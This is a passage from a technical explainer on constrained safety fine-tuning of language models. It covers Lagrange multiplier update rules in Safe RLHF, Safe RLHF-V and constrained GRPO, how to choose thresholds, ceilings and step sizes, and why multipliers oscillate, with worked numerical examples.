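The split also limits how much the multiplier can change the policy. As λ grows, the normalised objective approaches −c − (β/2)·k. The best policy for this limiting objective multiplies each reference probability by exp(−2c/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Raising λ can't bring the average cost below that policy's. With the β of 0.1 that Dai and colleagues used, a one-point difference in cost changes the odds between two responses by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly half a billion, so the limit has no practical effect, though it could with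 a much larger β.

### Two rules for updating the multiplier

The plain update, which is the usual one in safe reinforcement learning, adds a multiple of the violation and replaces any negative result with zero:

λ ← max(0, λ + α·violation)

Here α is the multiplier's step size. Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of the multiplier instead:

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·violation

The multiplier can be updated by a gradient step in either λ or ln λ, using the same term of the Lagrangian, λ·violation. The derivative of this term with respect to λ is the violation, while its derivative with respect to ln λ is λ times the violation, so the gradient for ln λ has an extra factor of λ.

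For example, if λ = 1, α = 0.01, and the average cost is 2 above the threshold, the logarithmic rule raises ln λ from 0 to 0.02 and λ to about 1.020. If the next violation is −1, ln λ falls by 0.01 × 1.020 to about 0.0098, and λ falls to about 1.010. The plain rule gives almost the same values, 1.02 and then 1.01. The rules diverge when λ is far from one, because a small logarithmic step changes λ by roughly α·λ²·violation.

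The plain rule can bring the multiplier λ to zero, and the cost then has no effect on training until the policy exceeds the limit again. The logarithmic rule needs no cut-off because it keeps λ positive, so some penalty on cost always remains, however small.

Dai and colleagues plot the multiplier λ and the moving average of the cost over the first round of Safe RLHF, in which the threshold was zero. Under their update rule, λ rises while the average cost is above zero, peaks when the average crosses zero, and falls while the average stays below. The researchers say that the smaller multiplier after the model meets the constraint avoids pushing harmlessness too far at the expense of helpfulness.

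The curve comes from a single run. It is fair evidence that the multiplier behaves as intended, but the multiplier would fall the same way after any drop in measured cost, including one caused by needless refusals.

### Safe RLHF-V: images and a cap on the multiplier

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that take both images and text. With these models, a picture can make a harmless-looking question harmful. The researchers built a dataset of images, prompts and pairs of responses covering 20 categories of harm, with separate preferences for helpfulness and safety. Because annotators often disagreed about whether an exchange was safe, the researchers graded harm as minor, moderate or severe instead of relying only on a safe-or-unsafe label.

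Training was much less stable than with text alone. Ji and colleagues report that ordinary multiplier updates could make the model collapse. They therefore use the plain rule with an upper limit:

λ ← λ + α·violation, kept between 0 and ν_max

The upper limit on the multiplier, ν_max, is called a budget bound, although it limits λ and not the amount of harm. It prevents a long series of violations from raising λ so high that the reward hardly affects training. But if the multiplier needed to meet the constraint is above ν_max, λ will stay at the cap and the policy will keep exceeding the threshold.

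The same paper's appendix gives Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule, which has no cap, so it is not entirely clear which rule produced the results. The published training curve fits the capped rule better. The multiplier rises quickly to the cap while the untrained model exceeds the threshold, stays there for a while, and then oscillates as the cost hovers near the threshold. It finally declines to zero, whereas under the logarithmic rule it could approach zero but never reach it.

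The multiplier's final value of zero is a little surprising. If the limit still held back helpfulness at the end of training, complementary slackness implies that the multiplier should settle at a positive value. A multiplier of zero could mean that, among the trained model's responses, the more helpful ones are no longer more harmful. It could also mean that the run stopped before the cost could rise again.

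Ji and colleagues trained three models of about seven billion parameters and had GPT-4o compare their responses with the original models' responses on five sets of prompts. A win rate of 50% would mean no change. All 15 combinations of model and prompt set scored above 50% on both safety and helpfulness, with averages of about 68% and 72% respectively. The paper's headline gains of 34.2% and 34.3% seem to be relative to the 50% baseline, since the average gains in win rate are closer to 20 percentage points.

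On the researchers' own prompts, LLaVA-1.5-7B won 96% of the safety comparisons after ordinary PPO training on safety preferences alone, but 58% after Safe RLHF-V. This is roughly what a constraint should do, since it stops rewarding further safety once the average cost is below the threshold. In the same test, Safe RLHF-V won 77% of the helpfulness comparisons.

The researchers also varied the multiplier's starting value on Qwen2-VL-7B. When they kept the multiplier fixed, both win rates depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values led to gibberish. But both win rates stayed at about 70% for every starting value when they updated it during training. This supports the idea that the loop finds a workable weight by itself, although a poor starting value may still waste training time.

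### Group-relative advantages instead of critics

Critics take up memory and can be hard to train. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, uses no critics. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. A constrained version needs four networks instead of six, but has to generate more responses per prompt.

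*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025), an early application of GRPO to safety, had no constraint. Its reward model scored each response for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and training maximised the sum of the four scores with equal fixed weights.

One way to add a multiplier to GRPO is to compute r − λ·c for each response and standardise the result within the group. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) shows that this interferes with the multiplier, because increasing λ changes the spread of the combined scores and the algorithm then divides by that spread. With several constraints, raising one multiplier also changes the effective weights on the reward and all the other costs. The paper proposes standardising the reward and each cost separately, then applying the multipliers.

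To see the problem in the two-response example, suppose the policy gives four responses, one harmful (reward 3, cost +3) and three safe (reward 1, cost −1). The table gives the harmful response's advantage under three methods.

| λ | Combine, then standardise | Standardise separately, then combine | Combine, then subtract only the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.50 |
| 0.6 | −1.73 | +0.69 | −0.30 |
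| 1 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 2 | −1.73 | −1.73 | −4.50 |

With two kinds of response, if the algorithm combines reward and cost before standardising, the multiplier determines only the sign of the advantages. Raising it from 0.6 to 2 does not change the policy update. With more than two kinds, the multiplier can still change how the responses rank, but not the overall size of their advantages.

Standardising reward and cost separately makes the advantage respond to λ, but it also changes the scale. Reward and cost now balance at λ = 1 instead of 0.5, because the costs in this group are twice as spread out as the rewards. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not preserve the original Lagrangian. The loop would compensate for a constant change of scale by reaching a different multiplier, but the spread varies from prompt to prompt, so the effective weight on cost varies too.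 A group whose costs differ only slightly can affect the policy as much as one that contains a very harmful response.

Girgis and colleagues also make the weights on reward and costs sum to one, much as Safe RLHF does by dividing by 1 + λ. They tested their method in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava or running low on battery no more than 1% of the time. With separate standardisation, the violation rates rose towards the limits, so the agent used the risk it was allowed. When the algorithm combined reward and costs before standardising, the rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small.

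Their larger tests involved driving and school mathematics, not harmful responses. A three-billion-parameter model planned routes under limits on collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction, each with a required success rate of 99%. On real road scenes, separate standardisation kept the car in the drivable area 92.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% for combining first and 89.1% for PPO-Lagrangian, all below the requirement. On a harder set of synthetic scenes, PPO-Lagrangian had the best overall driving score.

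In mathematics, the aim was to give short solutions while keeping the rate of correct answers above a threshold. With three billion parameters, the constrained GRPO model answered 80.2% correctly, compared with 64.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. With seven billion, the two were almost equal, at 88.7% and 89.1%. So dropping the critics doesn't seem to hurt much, and it may help smaller models.

Two other GRPO versions each leave out a term of the objective. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot-control models in a simulated world. It standardises reward and cost separately and updates the multiplier from each batch's violation, but it sets the KL weight to zero and relies on clipping to keep updates small. Clipping limits each update but not the total distance from the starting model. Without a KL penalty, the policy may also swing more sharply as λ changes, as it did in the two-response example.

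SAFETY-GRPO, from *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026), drops the helpfulness reward instead. Each response's reward is the negative of its violations, weighted by the multipliers. The target is the distribution closest to the current model's that meets the limits. Multiplying each response's probability by exp(−λ·c) and rescaling gives this distribution. If the model in the two-response example starts with both responses equally likely, a multiplier of only about 0.275 is needed to reach p = 0.25, because no reward favours the harmful response.

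### Testing constrained GRPO on harmful requests

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) tested constrained GRPO on harmfulness itself, using Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model for images and text. The limits allowed the model to help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. Each limit had its own multiplier, which followed the plain rule with a moving average and a cap of 10. Another open model supplied the costs by estimating the probability that a response gave harmful help or refused the request.

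On harmful prompts, Han's basic reward is one minus the estimated probability of harm, and the penalty is λ times the same probability. Subtracting the penalty from the reward gives 1 − (1 + λ) × probability, so standardising within the group cancels the factor 1 + λ exactly. The experimental results are consistent with this. When the algorithm combined the reward and penalty before standardising, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without making the model any less harmful. The table gives the share of harmful responses to about 1,000 adversarial prompts that Han did not use in training, averaged over three runs.

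| Method | No limits | Limits, original costs | Limits, corrected costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine, then standardise | 8.9% | not reported | 10.2% |
| Standardise separately, then combine | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Combine, then subtract only the average | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

The middle column shows that a suitable advantage was not enough. The scoring model's average probability of refusal on harmless prompts was 18%, but the labeled refusal rate was only 2%. The 10% refusal limit therefore seemed to be violated throughout training, and its multiplier rose to between 1.5 and 3.0. This pushed the model away from refusing, which worked against the limit on harm. A misplaced zero point in Safe RLHF's cost model would cause the same problem.

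Han corrected the cost scores with a function fitted to a few hundred labelled responses, which changes the level of the scores but never reverses their order. The corrected scores went into the penalty and the multiplier update. The basic reward kept the original scores because the correction gives many slightly different responses the same value, removing distinctions that GRPO needs to compare responses within a group. The refusal multiplier then stayed near zero. The model refused at most 2% of 400 harmless requests, so it did not become safer simply by refusing more of everything.

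Han tested whether the level of the scores was responsible by distorting a different scoring model's probabilities without changing their order. Raising each probability to the power 0.3, which makes it larger, drove both multipliers to their cap in all three runs. Cubing each probability made the limits seem satisfied, so the multipliers returned to zero and the model remained about as harmful as it was without limits.

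These results come from one small model trained for only 80 steps per run, and a language model judged most of the responses. A human reviewer labelled 200 of them and agreed with that judge fairly well. The cancellation follows from the formula, so it does not depend on model size. It is less certain how much separate standardisation and corrected costs would help a larger model. In Han's one test with an eight-billion-parameter model, the model already met the limits before training, so there were no violations for the corrected multipliers to reduce.

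## Settings that have to be tuned

A developer who uses a fixed weight has one number to tune. An adaptive multiplier adjusts the weight during training, but the developer has to choose the threshold, the starting value of λ and the step size α. Often the developer also has to choose a ceiling on λ, a window for averaging the cost, and a delay before the first multiplier update.

Of these settings, only the threshold changes the problem itself. The starting value, step size, window and delay affect how λ reaches its right value, and the ceiling affects the final result only if the right value lies above it. Poor choices would mostly waste time on a convex problem with unlimited training, but fine-tuning runs are short, and a policy that has learned to refuse everything because λ is too high may be slow to unlearn it. According to OmniSafe, Lagrangian methods are sensitive to these choices.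 If the starting value or step size is too large, the reward may stay low, and if either is too small, the policy may exceed the limit. Ji and colleagues found that the starting value made little difference, but they tested this on only one model.

### Settings in published runs

The table gives the settings for Dai and colleagues' three rounds of Safe RLHF. The last column comes from a training script for the released code, which the Safe RLHF team publishes under the name PKU-Alignment.

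| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Public script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Ceiling on λ | not listed | not listed | not listed | 5 |
| Averaging window | not listed | not listed | not listed | 128 |
| Start delay | not listed | not listed | not listed | 0 |
| KL weight β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

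The script's step size is ten times that of Safe RLHF's first round. Its KL weight is a tenth of Safe RLHF's, which generally makes the average cost more sensitive to λ. The columns are otherwise hard to compare because each round of Safe RLHF used a newly trained cost model. From the second round on, the team also added a small penalty on squared scores when training the cost model, which pulls scores towards zero. A threshold of −3 was therefore probably stricter in the second round than it would have been in the first.

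### How fast the logarithmic rule moves

Safe RLHF's logarithmic update changes λ by roughly α·v·λ² at each step, where v is the violation. The figures that follow are calculated from the update formula, not measured in a training run.

If v stays constant and we treat the updates as continuous, with t counting them, then

dλ/dt = α·v·λ²,  so  1/λ(t) = 1/λ(0) − α·v·t

Going from λ = a to λ = b takes (1/a − 1/b)/(α·v) updates. With α = 0.04 and a violation of v = 2, the formula gives 6.25 updates to go from 1 to 2, and the step-by-step rule passes 2 on the seventh update. The table compares step-by-step counts for the logarithmic rule and the plain rule, which adds 0.08 per update.

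| Change in λ | Logarithmic rule | Plain rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 1 | 1,240 updates | 13 updates |
| 0.1 to 1 | 114 | 12 |
| 1 to 2 | 7 | 13 |
| 1 to 5 | 11 | 50 |

Starting from λ = 1, the continuous formula reaches infinity after 12.5 updates. The actual rule moves in separate steps, so λ stays finite a little longer, reaching about 16 after 13 updates, 62 after 14 and 8,500 after 15. The 16th gives a number with about 300 digits, too large for the 32-bit format commonly used for such values. The plain rule would have reached only 2.28 after 16 updates.

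In a normal run, the cost falls as λ rises, and λ then stops growing. The violation stays constant only when the policy cannot lower the cost, for example because the threshold is lower than any score the model can reach. A multiplier that keeps growing is therefore a sign of another problem, but without a ceiling it can also ruin the run.

The same formula describes how λ shrinks while the policy meets the limit. After 100 updates with a violation of −2, λ has fallen from 1 to about 0.11. If the violation then changes to +2, perhaps because training has moved on to more provocative prompts, λ needs about another 100 updates to return to 1. Under the plain rule, λ would have reached zero after 13 updates and stayed there, so it would need only 13 to return to 1, however long the policy had met the limit. Some experiments are shorter than 100 updates, such as Han's constrained GRPO runs, which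 lasted only 80 steps.

### Choosing a starting value

If the multiplier λ starts too low, the policy spends the first part of training learning helpful but harmful responses. If it starts too high, the policy learns to refuse. Under the logarithmic rule, λ falls from a value that is too high much faster than it rises from one that is too low. Suppose the right value is 1 and α = 0.04. With a constant violation of −2, λ falls from 10 to 1 in 10 updates. With a constant violation of +2, it takes 114 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1. This favours starting too high, as long as the policy can recover from a short period of excessive caution.

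A developer can also estimate the right multiplier before training. Chittepu and colleagues do this in LARA, their method for steering a model without changing its weights. They sample several responses from the reference model for each of a small set of prompts and weight each response by exp((r − λ·c)/β). They then use binary search to find the λ at which the weighted average cost equals the threshold, which works because that average never rises as λ increases. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, this λ was 0.6. LARA uses it to choose among sampled responses, but a developer could also use it as the starting value for training.

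The estimate is less reliable when the KL penalty is weak (small β), because one response can then outweigh all the others in the sample, and the sample may not include the best responses for the new policy. Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error, but it contains a factor of exp(2(R + ΛC)/β), where R and C are the largest possible sizes of the reward and cost and Λ is the top of the search range. If R, C and Λ are all 1, this factor is about 55 for β = 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ for β = 0.1. The bound is then too loose to be useful, although the estimate may still be a reasonable first guess.

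### Choosing a ceiling

A ceiling on the multiplier gives little protection if it is too high, and keeps the policy over the limit if it is below the right value. In the two-response example with β = 1, a ceiling of 0.5 would hold the average cost at +1, however long training lasted.

When the algorithm divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, as Safe RLHF does, the ceiling on λ also sets a minimum weight for the reward. With the public script's ceiling of 5, the reward keeps at least a sixth of the combined weight. If the script follows the paper's logarithmic rule, λ would rise from 1 to the ceiling in five updates with the script's step size of 0.1 and a constant violation of 2. OmniSafe's sample code keeps λ from falling below zero but doesn't cap it.

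*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a specific rule for choosing the ceiling, though for simulated agents rather than language models. The researchers tried eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and set the ceiling at the largest value up to which the average return (the total reward in an episode) stayed above 75% of its level with no penalty. The ceiling was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in another two, so a ceiling that works for one task may be much too high or too low for another. On average, the adaptive multiplier peaked at between a quarter and just under half of its ceiling.

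This rule is based only on reward, so it doesn't ensure that the ceiling is high enough to meet the limit. It also requires trying a range of fixed weights, which is the search that an adaptive multiplier is supposed to replace. The researchers could run their trials on models they had already trained, but a language model would normally need a separate fine-tuning run for each fixed weight.

### The averaging window and the start delay

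The multiplier λ is adjusted using an estimate of the average cost over a window of recent responses. A short window makes this estimate noisy. If the costs of individual responses have a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of the average is 1 for 16 independent responses and about 0.35 for 128. With the shorter window, λ would often move noticeably even when the policy was exactly at the limit.

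A long window makes the multiplier react late. The public script generates 16 responses per batch on each processor, so a window of 128 responses covers eight batches on a single processor. Suppose the violation has been +2 for a while and then drops to −1. After five new batches, the average over the window is still slightly positive, so λ keeps rising even though the policy already meets the limit. λ starts to fall only after the sixth batch. A larger batch reduces noise without this lag, but each update takes more computation.

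The start delay keeps λ at its starting value for a number of steps to give the window time to fill and the critics time to learn. During the delay, the method is fixed weighting with that value as the weight. In the two-response example, a long delay with λ = 0 would let the policy move towards giving the harmful response 88% of the time. A delay is therefore safest when the starting value is already reasonable. With no delay, as in the public script, the first updates to λ depend on what the untrained model produces.

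### Rescaling the reward or the cost

Reward and cost scores have no natural unit. Two cost models can rank every response the same way and agree on which are harmful, while one gives scores ten times as large as the other. If every cost and the threshold are multiplied by ten, the multiplier λ has to be divided by ten to keep λ·c the same, and so would a fixed weight on the cost.

If the costs are multiplied by ten, an adaptive multiplier can adjust to the new value, but the old step size may no longer work under the plain rule. The violation is ten times as large, so λ moves ten times as far per update, and the right multiplier is ten times smaller, so the step is a hundred times larger relative to it. In the two-response example with β = 1, the right multiplier falls from 0.775 to 0.0775, and the initial violation, with both responses equally likely, rises from 1 to 10. With α = 0.01,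 the first update from zero takes λ to 0.1 instead of 0.01, which is already too high.

The logarithmic rule reacts differently because its step depends on the product of λ and the violation, in which the factor of ten cancels. Multiplying all rewards and β by the same number does not change the best policy for a given limit, but it scales the right multiplier by that number. The table shows how the size of each step changes relative to the right multiplier.

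| Change | Right multiplier | Relative step, plain rule | Relative step, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and threshold × 10 | ÷ 10 | × 100 | unchanged |
| Rewards and β × 10 | × 10 | ÷ 10 | × 10 |

The starting value and ceiling also have to change in proportion to the right multiplier, whichever rule the developer uses. Otherwise, a ceiling well above the right multiplier on one scale can be too low on another.

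The optimiser also affects how fast λ changes. SafePO, another library for safe reinforcement learning, updates λ with Adam, a common algorithm that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. Under a steady violation, λ then moves by about α per update whether the violation is 0.2 or 25. This makes the step less dependent on the cost scale, but it also means that a small persistent violation raises λ as fast as a serious one. With the starting value of 0.001 and step size of 0.035 in SafePO's example, λ would reach 1 in about 29 updates.

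Normalising the scores during training could put them on a standard scale, but subtracting a running average from the costs before measuring the violation removes the cost level that the threshold is meant to limit. Dividing the costs by their spread is safer, provided the threshold is divided by the same number. According to SafePO's documentation, normalising rewards did not consistently help in its robot simulations. The public Safe RLHF script normalises neither rewards nor costs.

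### What a threshold means as a harm rate

A threshold that is too strict makes the model overcautious and may be impossible to meet. One that is too loose allows more harm than the developer intended. Du and colleagues varied the threshold in their constrained training method and found, as expected, that a looser one made responses more helpful and less harmless. They chose 1.495 because it gave a good balance. This is a sensible way to pick a trade-off, but it is close to how a developer would tune a fixed weight, by trying several values and keeping the one with the best results. To set a limit in advance, the developer needs to know what the number means.

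Safe RLHF's classification loss treats σ(c), the sigmoid of the cost model's score for a response, as the probability that annotators would label that response harmful, so a score of −3 corresponds to roughly 4.7%. An average score can't be converted this way, because low scores can offset high ones. If 80% of responses score −6 and 20% score +9, the average is also −3, but the expected share of harmful responses is about 20%. The probabilities may also be inaccurate, because the scores are trained to fit the annotators' rankings as well as their harm labels.

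Dai and colleagues report that annotators labelled 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round, which used a threshold of −3. This does not establish that a threshold of −3 corresponds to a harmful response rate of 2.45%, because the prompts and the cost model changed between rounds, and another model could reach the same average cost with a very different spread of scores.

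A developer could calibrate the threshold with a pilot run:

1. Save several versions of the model with different average costs.
2. Have people label a few hundred responses from each version as harmful or harmless.
3. Compare the labelled harm rate with the average cost, and choose the threshold at which the rate is acceptable.

Suppose the harm rates were 12%, 5% and 2% at average costs of −1, −3 and −5. A developer who wanted at most 2% would choose −5 or lower. Going below −5 would leave a margin for sampling error, since a measured rate of 2% (10 harmful responses among 500) is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%.

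One can also use a fitted probability of harm as the cost, as Han did. The threshold is then an estimated harm rate, such as 0.02. But this cost, like the output of a plain safety classifier, barely separates a bad response from a far worse one.

The labels should preferably come from people. In Chittepu and colleagues' tests of LARA, increasing λ from 0 to 2 changed the harmlessness scores from a separate cost model, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely moved. The researchers attribute this to the judge merging helpfulness and harmlessness. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That is plausible, but the cost model might also have been measuring differences few readers would notice, and only human labels could show which explanation is right.

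Any calibration applies only to the cost model and mix of prompts it was done with, and to roughly similar policies. Training can also shift the policy towards responses whose harm the cost model underestimates, so the harm rate rises while the average cost stays at the threshold. Labelling a fresh sample of responses from the final model would reveal this.

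## Why the multiplier oscillates and overshoots

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the multiplier may not settle. It can climb past the right value and make the policy too cautious, then fall too far and let the harm return. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes oscillation and overshoot as a weakness of Lagrangian methods in safe reinforcement learning that causes agents to break the constraint during training.

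### Four causes

Unless λ hits zero, the plain rule keeps it equal to its starting value plus α times the sum of all violations so far. Engineers call this integral control, and Stooke and colleagues analyse the update in those terms. λ therefore peaks only when the average cost falls back to the threshold. This would do no harm if the policy adapted to each new λ immediately, because the cost would then reach the threshold exactly when λ reached its correct value.

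In practice, the policy needs many steps to adapt. In the two-response example with β = 1, a policy trained with no penalty gives the harmful response 88% of the time. If PPO's clipping kept that probability from falling by more than a tenth of its value per iteration, reaching 25% would take 12 iterations, and λ would keep rising until then. When the cost reached the threshold, λ would be too high and would push the cost below it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, also point out that the policy's training objective keeps changing, since the same policy gets a different combined score whenever the multipliers change.

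The averaging window adds a further delay, so λ can keep rising after the policy is back within the limit. Noise in the estimated cost can also start new oscillations.

Finally, the KL penalty gives the Lagrangian curvature in the policy, which pulls the policy towards one best response. But the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so λ slows down only when the policy's cost changes.

### The spiral without a KL penalty

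The two-response example without a KL penalty isolates the last cause. There is no noise, and both variables move by gradient steps of the same size η. The solution is p = 0.25 and λ = 0.5. If we write u = p − 0.25 and v = λ − 0.5, the Lagrangian 1 + 2p − λ(−1 + 4p) becomes

L = 1.5 − 4uv

The policy climbs this function and the multiplier descends it, so one simultaneous step gives

u ← u − 4ηv
v ← v + 4ηu

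When the policy is too harmful (u > 0), λ rises. When λ is too high (v > 0), p falls. Each variable drives the other, and the pair circles the solution. Squaring and adding the two new values makes the cross terms cancel:

(u − 4ηv)² + (v + 4ηu)² = (1 + 16η²)(u² + v²)

The squared distance from the solution therefore grows at every step, however small η is. With η = 0.05, a full turn takes about 32 steps and increases the distance by 87%. With η = 0.01, it takes about 157 steps and increases the distance by 13%.

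Suppose η = 0.05 and the run starts at p = 0.35 and λ = 0.5. On the 48th step, p reaches zero, its lower limit. After that, p and λ repeat a cycle of about 34 steps, in which p ranges from 0 to 0.59 and λ from 0.21 to 0.90. The average cost peaks at about +1.37, compared with +0.4 at the start of the run.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* derives the same behaviour for any problem in which the objective is a product of the two sets of variables. The matrix for one step has eigenvalues 1 ± iησ, where σ measures how strongly the variables affect each other (4 in the example). Their magnitude is always greater than one, so the iterates move outward.

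The order of the updates also matters. If λ is updated using the policy's new cost instead of its old one, and η is below 0.5, the policy and λ circle the solution without moving outward, but they still don't converge. Dai and colleagues' published formulas use the old cost.

### How a KL penalty limits the step size

A KL penalty can stop the spiral if the multiplier's steps are small enough. Suppose the policy adapts fully to each λ before the next multiplier update, so that p = σ((2 − 4λ)/β). As λ rises, the average cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by β, and this variance is 3 at the solution. If λ is a small distance δ above its right value, the violation is therefore about −(3/β)δ, and the plain rule gives

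δ ← (1 − 3α/β)·δ

The distance shrinks only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires α < 2β/3. If α is below β/3, λ approaches its right value from one side. If α is between β/3 and 2β/3, λ overshoots that value at every update, but by less each time.

Halving β therefore halves the largest usable step size. With β = 0.1, the limit is about 0.067. If the step size α is 0.1 and λ starts at 0.53, close to its correct value of 0.527, the error grows quickly. The fourth, fifth and sixth updates produce policies that give the harmful response 6%, 57% and 1% of the time.

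A delay lowers the limit on α. If λ responds to the violation from d updates earlier, the condition for convergence near the solution becomes α < (2β/3)·sin(π/(4d + 2)).

| KL weight β | Right λ | Largest α, no delay | Delay of 1 update | Delay of 8 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.062 |
| 0.1 | 0.527 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 0.503 | 0.0067 | 0.0033 | 0.0006 |

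A delay of one update halves the limit, and a delay of eight updates reduces it by a factor of about eleven. A long averaging window also lowers the limit, but by less than a fixed delay equal to the whole window, because a moving average delays recent costs less than older ones.

These limits apply to the plain rule. Near λ = 0.5, Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule moves λ about a quarter as far for the same α, so its limits are about four times as high there. For other problems, the variance of the cost replaces the factor of 3, so costs that vary more need smaller steps.

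### Fast policy, slow multiplier

A policy rarely adapts fully between multiplier updates. Suppose each policy step closes a fraction f of the gap between the policy's current log-odds of giving the harmful response and the best log-odds for the current λ. If both updates use values from the start of the step, λ returns to its correct value after a small disturbance only if α < β/3. Returning without oscillating requires the much stricter condition α ≤ fβ/12.

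The table shows what this means for β = 0.1 and f = 5%.

| Step size α | Behaviour of λ near the solution |
|---|---|
| 0.0004 | Settles without swinging |
| 0.01 | Swings with a period of about 51 steps, each swing 40% the size of the last |
| 0.03 | Swings with a period of about 30 steps, each swing 93% the size of the last |
| 0.04 | Swings with a period of about 26 steps, each swing 14% larger than the last |

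The usual theoretical remedy is to separate the timescales. Both step sizes shrink during training, but the multiplier's step size α shrinks faster, so its ratio to the policy's step size tends to zero. The policy then trains against an almost constant λ, and by the time λ has changed noticeably, the policy has almost adapted to the change.

At α = 0.0004, λ rises slowly: it would need more than 400 updates to go from zero to 0.527, even if the violation stayed at its maximum of 3. One could instead train the policy to near convergence for each λ, but repeating that training for every multiplier update takes a lot of computation, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* notes. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) finds λ before training the policy, by minimising an explicit formula for the dual function.

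Separating the timescales doesn't help without a KL penalty. A policy that adapts fully to λ would switch between always harmful and never harmful whenever λ crossed 0.5. The spiral still moves outward if the gradient steps have different sizes.

The formula also helps explain a small experiment in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. The experiment has two responses, β = 0.05 and a 30% limit on the probability of the more rewarding response. With step sizes of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier, the plain method oscillated and failed to converge. The cost has a variance of 0.21 at the solution, so the largest usable step is about 0.05/0.21, or 0.24. The experiment shows that a KL penalty does not guarantee convergence, but the same method should converge with smaller steps if it starts near the solution.

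### The average and the last iterate

Theory often guarantees only that the average over all the policies in a run is close to the solution. The reason is easiest to see for the constraint. Each update of the plain rule raises λ by at least α times the violation, since cutting off negative values can only increase the result. Adding up T updates gives

average violation ≤ (λ at the end − λ at the start) / (α·T)

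If λ stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. In the 34-step cycle above, λ never exceeds 0.90, so the average violation over the first 1,000 steps is at most 0.4/50, or 0.008. The policy at step 1,000 could still be anywhere in the cycle.

The guarantee extends to the reward when the problem is concave in the policy and linear in λ. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that this holds when the algorithm works directly with how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. Training normally updates the policy itself, where the problem is not concave. For that case, they cite a result that after K iterations of natural policy gradient, the error of the average is of order 1/√K for the reward and 1/K^(1/4) for the constraint violation. Reducing the bound on the constraint violation to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many iterations.

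To use the average policy, a developer would have to save many versions of the model and choose one at random for each prompt. Each saved version of a seven-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Some versions would also far exceed the limit on harm, even if the mixture met it.

Averaging the parameters of a large model is easy, although Pandit and colleagues object that it is not possible. However, the average generally gives a different policy from the mixture. Suppose a model has one parameter, the log-odds of the harmful response, and two saved versions give that response 2% and 48% of the time. The mixture, which chooses between them at random, gives it 25% of the time, while a model with their averaged parameters gives it about 12% of the time. With billions of interacting parameters, there is no general way to predict how the averaged model will behave.

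Developers normally deploy the last iterate, so a guarantee about the average over iterates provides little assurance about the model people use. Testing saved versions and choosing the best can help, but the developer then relies on the test rather than the convergence theorem.

### What a zero duality gap promises

A zero duality gap does not rule out oscillation, since the spiral occurs in a problem where the gap is exactly zero. Paternain and colleagues caution that their duality result does not make every constrained problem solvable in practice.

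For a neural network, the gap also depends on which policies the network can represent. In the extreme case where a network can only be always safe or always harmful, the best permitted reward in the two-response example without a KL penalty is 1, because always giving the harmful response breaks the limit. The dual function still has its minimum of 1.5 at λ = 0.5, so the gap is 0.5, and no multiplier could make this network mix the two responses.

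Real networks are far more flexible, and theory bounds the effect of their remaining limits. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) assumes that a network can approximate any policy to within an error ε. Considering only policies the network can represent can only lower the dual function, and the proof bounds how far its minimum falls. Part of that bound is the sum of the multipliers times ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor on later steps. The guarantee is weaker when the constraints need large multipliers, because an error in the cost then has a larger effect on the objective.

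*ConstrainedSQL* (2025) uses a primal-dual form of GRPO to train a language model to write database queries, and proves a similar result. The gap depends mainly on how closely the network can approximate the policies it needs, and it is zero if the network can represent them exactly, even though the problem is not convex in the parameters. The proof assumes bounded rewards and at least one parameter setting that satisfies every constraint with room to spare. According to Du and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse the same kind of gap for constrained alignment of language models.

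These theorems are reassuring for large networks, which can probably approximate the required policies well. But training may still stop at worse parameters or keep oscillating around good ones.

### Oscillation in language-model runs

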